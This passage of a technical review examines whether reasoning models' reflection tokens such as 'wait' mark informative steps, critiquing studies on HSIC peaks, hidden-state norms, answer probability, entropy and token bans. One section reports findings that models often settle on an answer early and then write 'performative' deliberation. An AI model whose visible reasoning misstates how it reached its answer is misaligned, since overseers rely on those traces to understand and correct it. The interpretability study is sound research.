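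Some of the charts are also based on few observations. The distilled Qwen-7B model had about 257 peaks in its 100 traces, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 30 charted tokens.

### Reasoning models against the models they came from

Qian and colleagues next compared each distilled model with the model DeepSeek had started from, to test whether the peaks come from training on reasoning. They could not do this for QwQ-32B because its developers have not disclosed its starting model.

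This comparison used both the prominence of peaks and the average height of the curve. Prominence is the distance of a peak from the median of its trace, divided by the IQR and averaged over all peaks.

| Starting model | Mean, before → after | Standard deviation, before → after | Prominence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 → 0.128 | 0.051 → 0.071 | 3.36 → 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.20 → 3.30 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 2.63 → 2.75 |
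| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.31 → 3.35 | 0.43 → 0.67 | 2.65 → 3.08 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.77 → 4.04 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 2.55 → 2.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.040 → 0.060 | 0.028 → 0.048 | 2.43 → 3.29 |

The mean is higher after distillation in all five pairs, by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.6. Qian and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models seem to carry more information relevant to correct reasoning at each step, and that the starting models have weaker peaks.

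The evidence on peaks is mixed. Prominence rises by about 35% in both Llama pairs, but by only 2% for Qwen2.5-32B and 5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most values in the table fall between the prominence of outliers in a normal distribution (about 2.2) and in an exponential distribution (about 3.0). The main exception is Llama-8B, whose peaks are more prominent than either distribution would predict, both before and after distillation. On GPQA and MedQA, prominence also rises for Llama-8B and Qwen-14B, but by smaller amounts (6% to 16%).

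Qian and colleagues also cite the reasoning models' larger standard deviation as a sign of stronger fluctuation, but doubling every value in a curve also doubles its standard deviation without changing its shape. Relative to the mean, distillation made the curves flatter in four of the five pairs. For Qwen2.5-32B, the standard deviation fell from 29% to 15% of the mean, and it rose only in the 70B pair.

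The difference in means is harder to dismiss because it appears in every pair, but it has several possible causes. The two models in a pair write different texts. Each model also produces its own encoding of the reference solution, so training changes both vectors in the comparison. Distillation may also have changed the typical distance between hidden states, and HSIC is sensitive to that distance. A cleaner test would run the same trace through both models, but Qian and colleagues do not describe one.

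The comparison shows that peaks exist before any fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Distillation sharpened them clearly in the Llama models but very little in two of the Qwen models. The distilled models had no RL training, so we can't infer from these results how RL affects the peaks.

### Other subjects and other bandwidths

Yauw and colleagues studied three of the same distilled models, Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B. They used 200 problems from each of four sets: GSM8K for mathematics, MBPP for short Python programs, a set of Boolean expressions for logic, and CommonsenseQA for everyday knowledge. They kept Tukey's rule but changed the reference. For mathematics, the reference was only the final number, one or two tokens long, instead of the worked solution Qian and colleagues had used. It was a reference program for code, a sentence stating the result for logic, and a written explanation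 for common sense.

Many traces had no peaks at all. The share of problems with at least one peak was:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63% | 79.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 54% | 100% | 95% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 96.5% | 87% | 91.5% | 89.5% |

Qwen-14B averaged 18 peaks per trace in the experiment by Qian and colleagues, whereas in the one by Yauw and colleagues it had none on 65% of the mathematics problems. The two experiments differ in problem set, reference, length limit and possibly bandwidth, so it's unclear which difference removed the peaks. But if the peaks disappear from most traces when such settings change, they are probably not a fixed feature of how the model reasons. Yauw and colleagues attribute the empty cells for Qwen-7B to the way its bandwidth interacts with references in ordinary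 language.

They tested this by repeating the analysis of Qwen-7B at five bandwidths. On mathematics, the share of problems with a peak rose from 52% at a bandwidth of 10 to 94% at 200. On logic it fell from 41.5% to zero and then climbed to 60.5%. (They say that the repeat at their usual bandwidth of 50 reproduces the main analysis, but for code it gives 94% where the main table has 79.5%.)

The kind of token at the peaks changed as well. These are the categories to which the three commonest peak tokens belong:

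| Subject | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | punctuation | punctuation, spaces | spaces, digits | punctuation, spaces | punctuation, spaces |
| Code | punctuation | punctuation | punctuation | punctuation, reasoning words | punctuation, reasoning words |
| Logic | punctuation | no peaks | no peaks | reasoning words | reasoning words |
| Common sense | reasoning words, punctuation | punctuation | punctuation, letters | reasoning words | reasoning words |

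Yauw and colleagues conclude that peaks fall on punctuation and spaces at narrow bandwidths, and on reasoning words such as "So", "The", "I", "Let" and "Wait" at wide ones. This holds for three of the four subjects, but not for mathematics, the subject of the original claim. In mathematics, punctuation and spaces dominate at every bandwidth except 50, where the top tokens are a line break, a double space and the digit 0.

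The leading peak words differ between models. Yauw and colleagues report that, at their chosen bandwidths, the leading peak words in mathematics are "So", "Let", "Okay" and "That" for Qwen-14B, and "Total", "First", "Next", "Finally" and "Calculate" for Llama-8B. The Llama words resemble steps in a worked solution, and none expresses doubt.

Part of the difference between the two teams may come from labelling. Qian and colleagues name a state after the token the model is about to produce. Yauw and colleagues pair each state with a token without saying whether the model has just processed that token or is about to produce it. The state between a line break and a following "So" could therefore be labelled with either token. Qian and colleagues also don't say how many peaks fell on the punctuation they left out of their list of thinking tokens. But labelling can't explain why the tokens change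 with bandwidth, because Yauw and colleagues used the same method throughout.

### Peaks and late-settling predictions

Yauw and colleagues also compared the peaks with deep-thinking tokens, a category they take from Chen and colleagues. To find these tokens, researchers read a next-token prediction from every layer of the model and check how early it agrees with the final one. For some tokens the prediction settles halfway through the layers, but a token counts as deep-thinking only if its prediction settles in roughly the last 15%.

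Between 63% and 94% of peak tokens were deep-thinking tokens, depending on the model and subject. Yauw and colleagues call this decisive evidence that peaks are a subset of the tokens that need the most computation. They propose using peaks to pick out the few deep-thinking tokens relevant to the answer.

Deep-thinking tokens make up 46% to 76% of all tokens, so randomly chosen tokens would overlap with them at that rate, which makes the overlap figures for peaks less impressive. The lowest figure, 63% for Llama-8B on code, is within this range and may be no better than chance. The highest, 94% for Qwen-14B on logic, is at most about twice the chance rate. Peaks seem to favour positions where the model's next-token prediction settles late, but the preference is moderate.

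Deep computation also needn't involve reflection, since the most common deep-thinking tokens were spaces, punctuation and function words. In discussing the low figure for code, Yauw and colleagues suggest that words like "Wait" and "So" may settle in the middle layers more often than programming symbols do, which would mean that "Wait" tends to be computed less deeply than a comma in a line of code.

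### Three samples of the same problem

If peaks mark the steps that a problem requires, similar peaks should recur when the model writes a new trace for the same problem. Yauw and colleagues generated three traces for each of the 200 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7 and measured the overlap of the peak sets *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃:

$$J_3 = \frac{|P_1 \cap P_2 \cap P_3|}{|P_1 \cup P_2 \cup P_3|}$$

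Suppose the first trace has peaks at "Okay", "So" and "Let", the second at "Okay", "So" and "Hmm", and the third at "Okay", "Wait" and "The". Only one of the six different words, "Okay", is in all three sets, so the overlap is 1/6, or 0.17. The paper defines the overlap in terms of positions, but its discussion treats the sets as sets of words. Comparing words makes more sense, because position 200 in one trace has nothing to do with position 200 in another.

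Average overlap was 0.23 for Qwen-7B, 0.28 for Qwen-14B and 0.09 for Llama-8B, counting only problems with at least one peak. Three-way overlap is a strict measure, and Yauw and colleagues don't report the overlap expected by chance. Still, most peak words in one trace evidently don't recur in the other two.

The peaks that recur most are at the beginning of the trace. The most stable peak token for Qwen-14B was "Okay", with 55 stable occurrences in the 94 problems that had peaks. For Qwen-7B it was "First", and for Llama-8B it was a line break. The three models open nearly every trace with these tokens. When Qwen-14B is about to write its opening "Okay", it has processed the problem but has not yet written any reasoning to reflect on.

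Yauw and colleagues think the particular peak tokens vary from sample to sample but the presence or absence of peaks is reproducible, so they don't conclude that the measure is unreliable. They recommend reading single-sample studies, including the original one, as claims about the distribution of peaks rather than about individual tokens. On that reading, a researcher may say that peaks often fall on certain words, but can't claim that a particular "Wait" in one trace was a step the problem required.

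They give little evidence that the presence of peaks is reproducible. They cite the share of problems with no peaks in any of the three samples, which is 36% for Qwen-7B, 53% for Qwen-14B and 2% for Llama-8B. Each figure combines all three samples, so it doesn't show how much the samples differ.

### "Genuine" and "lucky" solutions

The follow-up claims that problems a model really understands produce fewer and weaker peaks than problems it solves by luck. Yauw and colleagues suggest that sound reasoning needs only a few sharply placed anchors, while lucky traces contain diffuse activity from unstable computation.

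They sorted the mathematics problems into three groups, adapting a scheme by Sahoo and colleagues. They call a problem Genuine if the model solves it in all three samples and the peak sets share at least one element, Lucky if the model solves it at least once and the peak sets share no elements, and Silent if the model never solves it. Because the definition of Genuine includes peak overlap, any comparison of peaks between groups is partly circular.

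The reported direction also appears to be wrong. Yauw and colleagues compare the number of peaks in the groups using a rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and whose sign depends on the convention used. They get −0.83, −0.93 and −0.66 in the three models, and interpret the minus sign as "Genuine problems have fewer". But an appendix compares Genuine problems with only the Lucky problems that have no peaks, and the correlation there is exactly −1. Genuine problems must have at least one peak, so a negative value must mean that they have more peaks than Lucky ones. The average peak strength on Llama-8B is also higher for Genuine problems (3.14) than for Lucky ones (2.85).

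With the direction corrected, the way problems were sorted into the Genuine and Lucky groups explains much of the result. A problem with many peaks is more likely to be labeled Genuine because it has more chances of an overlap across three samples, and one without peaks can't be labeled Genuine. On Qwen-14B, 99 of the 120 Lucky problems had no peaks in any sample.

The label "Lucky" also seems misleading. The Genuine and Lucky groups together contain 159 problems for Qwen-7B, 188 for Qwen-14B and 116 for Llama-8B, exactly the number that each model solved in all three samples. So the Lucky group seems to consist of problems that the model solved every time without overlapping peaks, and the Silent group of all problems that it failed at least once.

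The published counts do allow a fairer comparison, between problems that a model solved three times out of three and all the others:

| Model | Solved every time: share without peaks | Failed at least once: share without peaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58 of 159 (36%) | 14 of 41 (34%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99 of 188 (53%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1 of 116 (1%) | 3 of 84 (4%) |

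The two shares are close within each model, so whether a problem produces peaks evidently has little to do with whether the model solves it reliably, although 12 problems are too few to say much about Qwen-14B's failures. Yauw and colleagues also found no clear link between overlap and success. Among problems with peaks, overlap didn't differ significantly between those solved every time and the rest (*p*-values from 0.07 to 0.31).

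Qwen-14B solved 99 problems on all three attempts with no detected peaks. This is a problem for the view that peaks mark steps on which the answer depends. The peaks may be missing because GSM8K is easy, because a bare number is a poor reference, or because detecting them required another bandwidth. Each of these explanations would make the peaks depend more on how they are measured and less on the reasoning.

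### The length of the hidden state

Researchers can also look for special steps without knowing the answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, a spotlight paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, used the length of the hidden state. For a vector *h* with coordinates *h*₁ to *h*_d, the length, or norm, is

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

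Researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large set. For each question, they had a model write one response with explicit reasoning and one that tried to answer directly, then selected the features that were much more active in the first. In the Qwen3 models, both these reasoning features and the norm became strong in about the last quarter of the layers.

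A simple argument connects the two. If the features point in nearly perpendicular directions and describe the state well, Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 \approx \sum_i z_i^2$$

where *zᵢ* is the activation of feature *i*. Reasoning features that become active on top of the others will make the vector longer. The reverse doesn't follow for a single state, because any strongly active feature lengthens it, whether or not it has to do with reasoning.

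Zhang and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the norm and the activity of the reasoning features. But they calculated these across all layers, and both quantities rise towards the end of the network, so the two would correlate strongly even if they were highest on different tokens. The paper claims only a partial overlap between the tokens where each is high, and its examples of words with high norms in late layers are "if" and "but".

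The norm also correlates with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction (0.52 to 0.67), so it tends to be high where probability is spread over many tokens. This fits with the peaks at sentence openings, where many continuations are possible. It fits less well with the explanation Zhang and colleagues favour, that critical tokens need a sharper separation between logits and hence a longer vector, because sharper separation would normally mean lower entropy.

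They find peaks in the norm while a model is writing by applying Tukey's rule with the same factor of 1.5. They then use the peaks to intervene, for instance by running a state through the same layer again, and report an average relative gain of 4.5% across benchmarks and 9.1% on the hardest ones. One of their three methods generates several responses and selects the one with the largest total norm over all tokens. Longer responses tend to have larger totals because they have more tokens, so some of that method's gain may come from favoring length. The same problem affects their finding that total norms are higher on hard benchmarks, where traces are usually longer.

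In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues add that the norm rises sharply in the Qwen3 models and gradually in the Llama model. They attribute the sharp rise to RL and the gradual one to fine-tuning, but the two model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. They are more careful in the paper, where they note that the norm varies with a task's subject and difficulty and call it an incomplete description of reasoning.

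The norm matters here mainly because it could be another explanation for the information peaks. On one possible reading, the samples in the HSIC estimate are the coordinates of the vectors. In that case, at a wide bandwidth the estimate grows with the square of the norm, so doubling a state's length without changing its direction would quadruple the estimate. Some information peaks could then occur only because the vectors are long, and they would appear even if the reference solution belonged to another problem.

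Two checks would help settle this. The first is to scale all states to the same length before estimating HSIC. The second is to pair each trace with the solution to a different problem. If the peaks stay where they are, they don't depend on the correct answer. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Yauw and colleagues describe either check.

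## What hidden states and answer probabilities show around "wait"

Some HSIC peaks fall just before a reflection token, but it is hard to tell how much they depend on the correct answer. Researchers have also looked for features inside the model that make "wait" likely, tracked the probability of the answer along a trace, and measured how uncertain the model is about its next token, all of which can help check whether anything special happens there. A hidden state from before "wait" may help explain why the model writes it, while a change in these measurements a few sentences later could come from the word or from the calculation that follows it.

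### Features that promote or suppress the word

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the distilled Llama-8B model, one of the models in which Qian and colleagues found peaks. They read the hidden state just before "wait", about halfway through the model's layers. To break this state into features, they trained a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes two models with one shared set of features. They used 32,768 features to describe the distilled model and its base model.

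They then scored each feature by how much the probability of "wait" would fall without it. Let *M* be the total probability of all spellings of "wait" as the next token. The contribution of feature *j* is

$$m_j = M - M(f_j = 0)$$

where *f*ⱼ is the feature's activation. If *M* is 0.40 normally and 0.25 with the feature switched off, the contribution is 0.15. Switching off every feature in turn would take more than 32,000 runs of the model per trace, so Troitskii and colleagues estimated the contributions from the gradient of *M*. They averaged the estimates over 620 traces, each cut off before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

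Features that promote "wait" were bound to exist, because the model computes the word's probability from its hidden state. To find out what else these features do, Troitskii and colleagues used steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state at every new token. They steered with each of the 100 features at ten strengths, positive and negative, on a single problem (find three primes that add up to 100), starting just before the first "wait".

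Many of the promoting features soon produced strings like "WaitWait" when strengthened and made "wait" disappear when reversed. Troitskii and colleagues' best guess is that these features simply contribute to producing the word.

The suppressing features had more varied effects. Strengthening them could make the model go back to its initial approach, recall loosely related knowledge, or repeat that it didn't know. Several features made the model wrap up when adjusted in one direction and keep reasoning when adjusted in the other, for instance by double-checking whether another solution existed. In at least two of the printed examples, the model still opened with "Wait" while a suppressing feature was strengthened, so these features evidently influence more than the word itself.

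The effects may partly reflect the size of the added vector. At the highest strength, 1.5, the vector is one and a half times as long as the hidden state, and some of the resulting text is close to nonsense. Without a comparison to a random vector of the same length, we can't tell how much of the change is specific to the feature.

Troitskii and colleagues also steered with four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, a standard subset of MATH, during the first 100 tokens of each response. Accuracy was 81% without steering. It was between 79% and 84% with the three suppressing features, differences that could be due to chance, and fell to 61% with the one promoting feature. All four features made responses longer, by a median of 21% to 45%.

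These experiments support the idea that the state before "wait" affects how the trace continues. They don't measure whether that state contains information about the correct answer.

### The step after the word

The text after "Wait" usually reads like reflection. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the traces of two small distilled models at blank lines. They had other language models label each step as a statement, a summary, a reflection or a divergence (a new approach). "Wait" opened a reflection step more than 90% of the time, and "Alternatively" opened a divergence more than 95% of the time.

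However, the labelling models' input included the opening word, and "Wait" alone is a strong hint. Deleting it before labelling would better show what the rest of the step contains. The category also covers any doubt or self-check, so a re-check that changes nothing counts the same as a correction.

Ling and colleagues also trained a linear readout to estimate, from the hidden state, how much of the trace is complete. The estimate tends to drop at words like "Wait" and "Hmm". The hidden state thus seems to encode that more text is coming, which is different from encoding the answer.

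Their paper also reports that in the distilled Qwen-32B model, "wait" comes after a token containing a blank line about 81% of the time on MATH-500. Most states just before "wait" are therefore also states at a paragraph break, so reflection is as hard to distinguish from the start of a new sentence here as it is with the HSIC peaks.

### The probability of the answer along a trace

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which is much closer to accuracy. They cut a trace off at successive points and asked the model for its answer at each one. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the probabilities of the digits. If the model gives the first 5 of "55" a probability of 0.8, and the second 5 a probability of 0.9 given the first, the answer's probability is 0.72.

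They found that this probability often rises suddenly rather than gradually. They located the jump by comparing the average probability over the four steps before each point with the average over the four steps after it, then picking the point with the largest increase.

The pencil problem shows how this works. These probabilities are invented:

| Text up to and including | Probability of 55 |
|---|---|
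| Three boxes of 24 make 62 pencils. | 0.10 |
| She gives away 17, | 0.10 |
| and 62 − 17 = 45. | 0.02 |
| Wait, | 0.04 |
| 3 × 24 is 72, not 62. | 0.72 |
| So she has 72 − 17 = 55 left. | 0.98 |
| Wait, let me check that. | 0.96 |
| 55 + 17 = 72, and 72 is 3 × 24. | 0.99 |
| Yes, 55. | 0.99 |

The first four values average 0.065 and the next four average 0.91, a difference of about 0.85. Moving the dividing point down one row reduces the difference to 0.76, so the jump comes between "Wait," and the corrected multiplication. Hwang and colleagues call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall, so the first "Wait" here is a rethink and the second is a recall. In this example, the word itself adds only 0.02 to the answer's probability, while the multiplication adds 0.68.

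Hwang and colleagues compared two 32B models from the Qwen2.5 family. The distilled Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 samples, while s1.1-32B was fine-tuned on only about 1,000 reasoning traces. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as the distilled model and a similar number of recalls. They plot the number of rethinks and recalls and compare the models by ratio, but don't state an overall share for each use.

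They also looked at the largest rise in the answer's probability within 384 tokens of a rethink. In s1.1, only 1.6% of rethinks preceded a rise of close to 100 percentage points. A rise of more than 80 points was about four times as likely after a rethink in the distilled model as in s1.1. More training data was therefore associated with fewer, better-placed "waits".

It is less clear that "wait" is connected to the rises. The labels depend only on position, so an unproductive re-check of an early step counts as a rethink if the jump comes later. Every trace also has a largest increase somewhere, even if the probability climbs steadily, and 384 tokens is enough for several paragraphs of calculation. A comparison with rises after "So" or "Now" would help, but Hwang and colleagues report rises only for "wait". They describe their findings as correlational.

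In another of their results, the distilled model gave "Wait" a higher average probability at paragraph openings in traces that ended wrongly (25.8%) than in traces that ended correctly (15.4%). "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern, with 1.6% in wrong traces and 4.1% in correct ones. The questions ranged from MATH-500 to graduate-level science, and harder questions probably produce both more doubts and more mistakes, so the difference doesn't mean that "wait" causes errors.

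### Beliefs on easy and hard questions

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can track which option a model favours without interrupting it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's hidden states which option it would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct.

Their main probe combined the states of all tokens so far, weighting some more than others. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe's accuracy averaged 88% across positions in the trace. A linear probe that read one token's state at a time was 32% accurate, little better than the 28% for a control probe trained on random labels.

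This bears on the HSIC results because HSIC also compares one state at a time with the answer. Most single states evidently don't contain the model's choice in a form a linear probe can read. A few might, as the peaks would suggest, and a probe tested at every position would still do badly on average.

On MMLU-Redux, the main probe could often predict the choice from the start of the trace, well before a second language model could predict it from the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing out deliberation after its choice is practically settled. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, the probe and the text-reading model improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, their rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS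 120B (0.435 and 0.227).

Boppana and colleagues then asked whether turning points in the text are performative too. They had a language model mark steps where the reasoning model backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered. Its instructions gave "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm" as cues, so the marked steps should overlap heavily with reflection tokens, although the marking model was supposed to skip cases with no real change of course.

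On MMLU-Redux, they separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Turning points per 100 steps were:

| Model | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Turning points are thus about twice as common when the model is less sure. The counts don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Turning points are far from absent in the confident traces, and the other traces need not contain a shift, since a probe's estimate could stay at 60% throughout.

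It is also unclear whether the model's belief changes before or after it expresses a reconsideration. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one, which would put the change of belief first. But the pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, where the reasoning seemed more genuine. For GPT-OSS, the main text and an appendix are inconsistent about which comes first. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that the results change substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift, and conclude that there is no simple local relationship.

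In one example, a question about the term "New World Order", the confidence of DeepSeek-R1's probe was over 90% from the first step, but the model still went through all four options three times. In another, a question about Python, the model wrote at step 38 that the syntax had changed between versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

### Next-token entropy and "forking" tokens

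Next-token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, it is zero if one token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%. In the earlier example, where "So" had a probability of 73% and "Wait" 27%, it is 0.58.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. (They are not the Wang and colleagues cited by Kou and colleagues.) About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, which is close to the value for two equally likely tokens. "Wait" was among the words with the highest average entropy, along with "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose". Word endings and fragments of code and formulas had the lowest averages.

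These are averages for each word, so a word can't reach the top just by being common, as it can in the charts of peak words. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that "wait", "check" and "hold" are frequent among the top 5% of tokens by entropy, but these are raw counts that don't adjust for how common each word is overall.

Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking" tokens because the model could take the reasoning in different directions at these points. They tested this by changing the sampling temperature only where entropy was above 0.672. Lowering the temperature at these tokens reduced AIME scores more than lowering it at all the others. Raising it at these tokens worked much better than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the output nonsensical.

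They then trained models with RL, computing the updates from only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well as one trained on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on only the other four fifths gave much worse results. This is good evidence that high-entropy tokens matter as a group, but the group includes words like "thus" and "suppose", so it is only weak evidence about "wait" in particular.

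*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports an average probability of 0.88 for "wait" where a model wrote it. This does not necessarily contradict the word's high average entropy, because entropy also depends on how the remaining 0.12 is distributed. The entropy is 0.37 if the 0.12 goes to a single token, but it is above Wang and colleagues' threshold if the 0.12 is spread evenly over 13 or more tokens.

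The figure of 0.88 also covers only places where the model wrote "wait", and the word tends to be likely in those places. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 90% at 20 paragraph openings and 1% at another 80. Its average probability is then 19% over all the openings, but 86% over those where the model writes it. The low averages that Hwang and colleagues found at paragraph openings are therefore compatible with high confidence where the model writes the word. The studies also used different models and samples, so the entropy of "wait" may vary between them.

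### Uncertainty about the next word and information about the answer

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, while mutual information with the answer measures how much the hidden state reveals about the answer. Suppose the model has finished the pencil problem and is equally likely to continue with "So" or "Therefore". The entropy is 0.69 nats, but the choice has no bearing on the answer. After "72 − 17 =", the model is almost certain to write 55, so the entropy is close to zero, yet the model's output layer can decode the answer directly from the hidden state. A token with almost no entropy may therefore be one of the best places to find usable information about the answer.

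Detecting a mistake is also different from knowing the answer. Before the first "Wait" in the pencil trace, the model's state might encode that 45 is wrong without encoding 55. If all 1,000 possible AIME answers are equally likely, ruling out one provides only 0.0014 bits of information. Ruling out a likelier answer provides more, but "wait" could still mark a useful detection of an error without being an information peak.

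### Which measures agree

The measures differ in where they take their reading and whether they involve the correct answer at all:

| Measure | Where it reads | Uses the correct answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC (Qian and colleagues) | State before the word | Yes | Some peaks at reflection tokens |
| Features (Troitskii and colleagues) | State before the word | No | Some features change how the reasoning continues |
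| Next-token entropy (Wang and colleagues) | State before the word | No | High on average at "wait" |
| Answer probability (Hwang and colleagues) | Successive points in the trace | Yes | Many "waits" near the jump, others after it |
| Probe of the model's choice (Boppana and colleagues) | All states so far | No | More turning points in less confident traces, no consistent timing |

The features and the entropy results fit the idea that the model often reaches a decision point just before "wait", but they don't show that its state there is rich in information about the correct answer. Answer probability is the best independent test of that more specific claim, and it gives only partial support. Some "waits" come shortly before a large gain in this probability, but recalls come after the gain by definition, and Hwang and colleagues don't show that the state just before the word already contains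 the answer. The probe results weigh against any general rule that a turning point in the text marks a change in the model's belief.

None of these four studies computed HSIC on its own traces. Similar lists of words are weak evidence that their measures peak where HSIC does, because two measures can favour the same kinds of word and still pick out different places. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compared next-token entropy with attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the earlier text, and found that their peaks generally didn't coincide within the same trace. Of the measures compared with HSIC peaks so far, only the layer at which a prediction settles was measured on the same traces. Yauw and colleagues found that it overlapped moderately with the peaks.

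A direct comparison would be feasible because Hwang and colleagues used distilled Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, which Qian and colleagues had also tested. Researchers could compute HSIC and answer probability on the same traces from these models, then compare the peaks before "Wait" with other paragraph breaks in each trace. If the peaks reflect progress towards the answer, the correct answer should be more probable at the peaks, or soon after them, than at the other breaks.

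## What happens when reflection tokens are suppressed

If accuracy depends on reflection tokens, a model that can't write them should get more answers wrong. Three teams tested this in June 2025. Qian and colleagues saw accuracy fall, while the other two found that models mostly kept their accuracy and wrote much shorter traces.

### How a ban works

Suppression changes the logits just before the model draws its next token. Take the pencil trace after "62 − 17 = 45." again, this time with three possible next tokens:

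| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit after the ban | Probability after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 2 | 66.5% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Wait | 1 | 24.5% | −∞ | 0% |
| But | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 11.9% |

A logit of minus infinity contributes zero to the softmax formula, so the model can never draw "Wait". Its 24.5% goes to the other two tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had. "So" gets most of it, although the sum is wrong and "But" would be a better way to continue. If *B* is the total probability of all banned tokens at this position, the new probability of any other token is

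$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - B}$$

The ban makes little difference where *B* is small. But if "Wait" had a probability of 88%, the ban would multiply every other probability by more than eight, and the model would have to continue with something it would rarely write there. At temperature 0, a ban matters only when the banned token is the most likely one. The model then writes the next most likely token instead.

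Some researchers subtract a penalty from the logit instead of removing the token. Subtracting 3 from the logit of "Wait" in the example lowers its probability to 1.6%. Kou and colleagues set the logits to minus infinity when they tested the word lists from two other studies on their own models.

Words that consist of several tokens need an extra rule. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) block the last token of such a word once the model has written the others. If "Alternatively" consists of three tokens, the model can still write the first two but must then continue with a different token.

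Banning "Wait" doesn't change the hidden state from which the model would have written it, and later positions can still use the computation behind that state. A ban therefore tests the effect of the word and the text it leads to, not the effect of the information at the peak. Accuracy could fall even if the state before the word held no unusual information about the answer.

### Three experiments

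Qian and colleagues set the probability of a growing number of thinking tokens to zero and, for comparison, banned the same number of randomly chosen other tokens. They tested on mathematics benchmarks (the paper uses GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024) at temperature 0. Accuracy fell considerably as they banned more thinking tokens, though not steadily, while the random bans had little or no effect. They conclude that thinking tokens are critical to reasoning. They don't state a token limit or report how the ban changed the length of the traces.

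Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who measured next-token entropy, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, bans 17 words: again, ah, alternative, alternatively, another, any, but, check, double-check, hmm, however, maybe, now, oh, other, verify and wait. They chose these from frequent words in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. They banned every token that contains one of the words, except unsuitable matches such as "Ohio", which they excluded by hand.

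Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens, and a trace that reached the limit counted as wrong. These are the results for three models trained with RL, including AMC 2023, a mathematics competition easier than AIME:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (%), normal → NoWait | Average tokens, normal → NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3 → 95.5 | 7,542 → 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 14,142 → 11,907 |
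| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0 → 96.0 | 6,366 → 4,524 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 15,161 → 11,185 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5 → 96.7 | 6,424 → 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 12,720 → 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 14,987 → 12,930 |

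Wang and colleagues say they ran each benchmark five times. An AIME test has 30 problems, so a 2-point change is three answers out of 150 and could easily be chance. The reduction in length, 13% to 31%, is much clearer.

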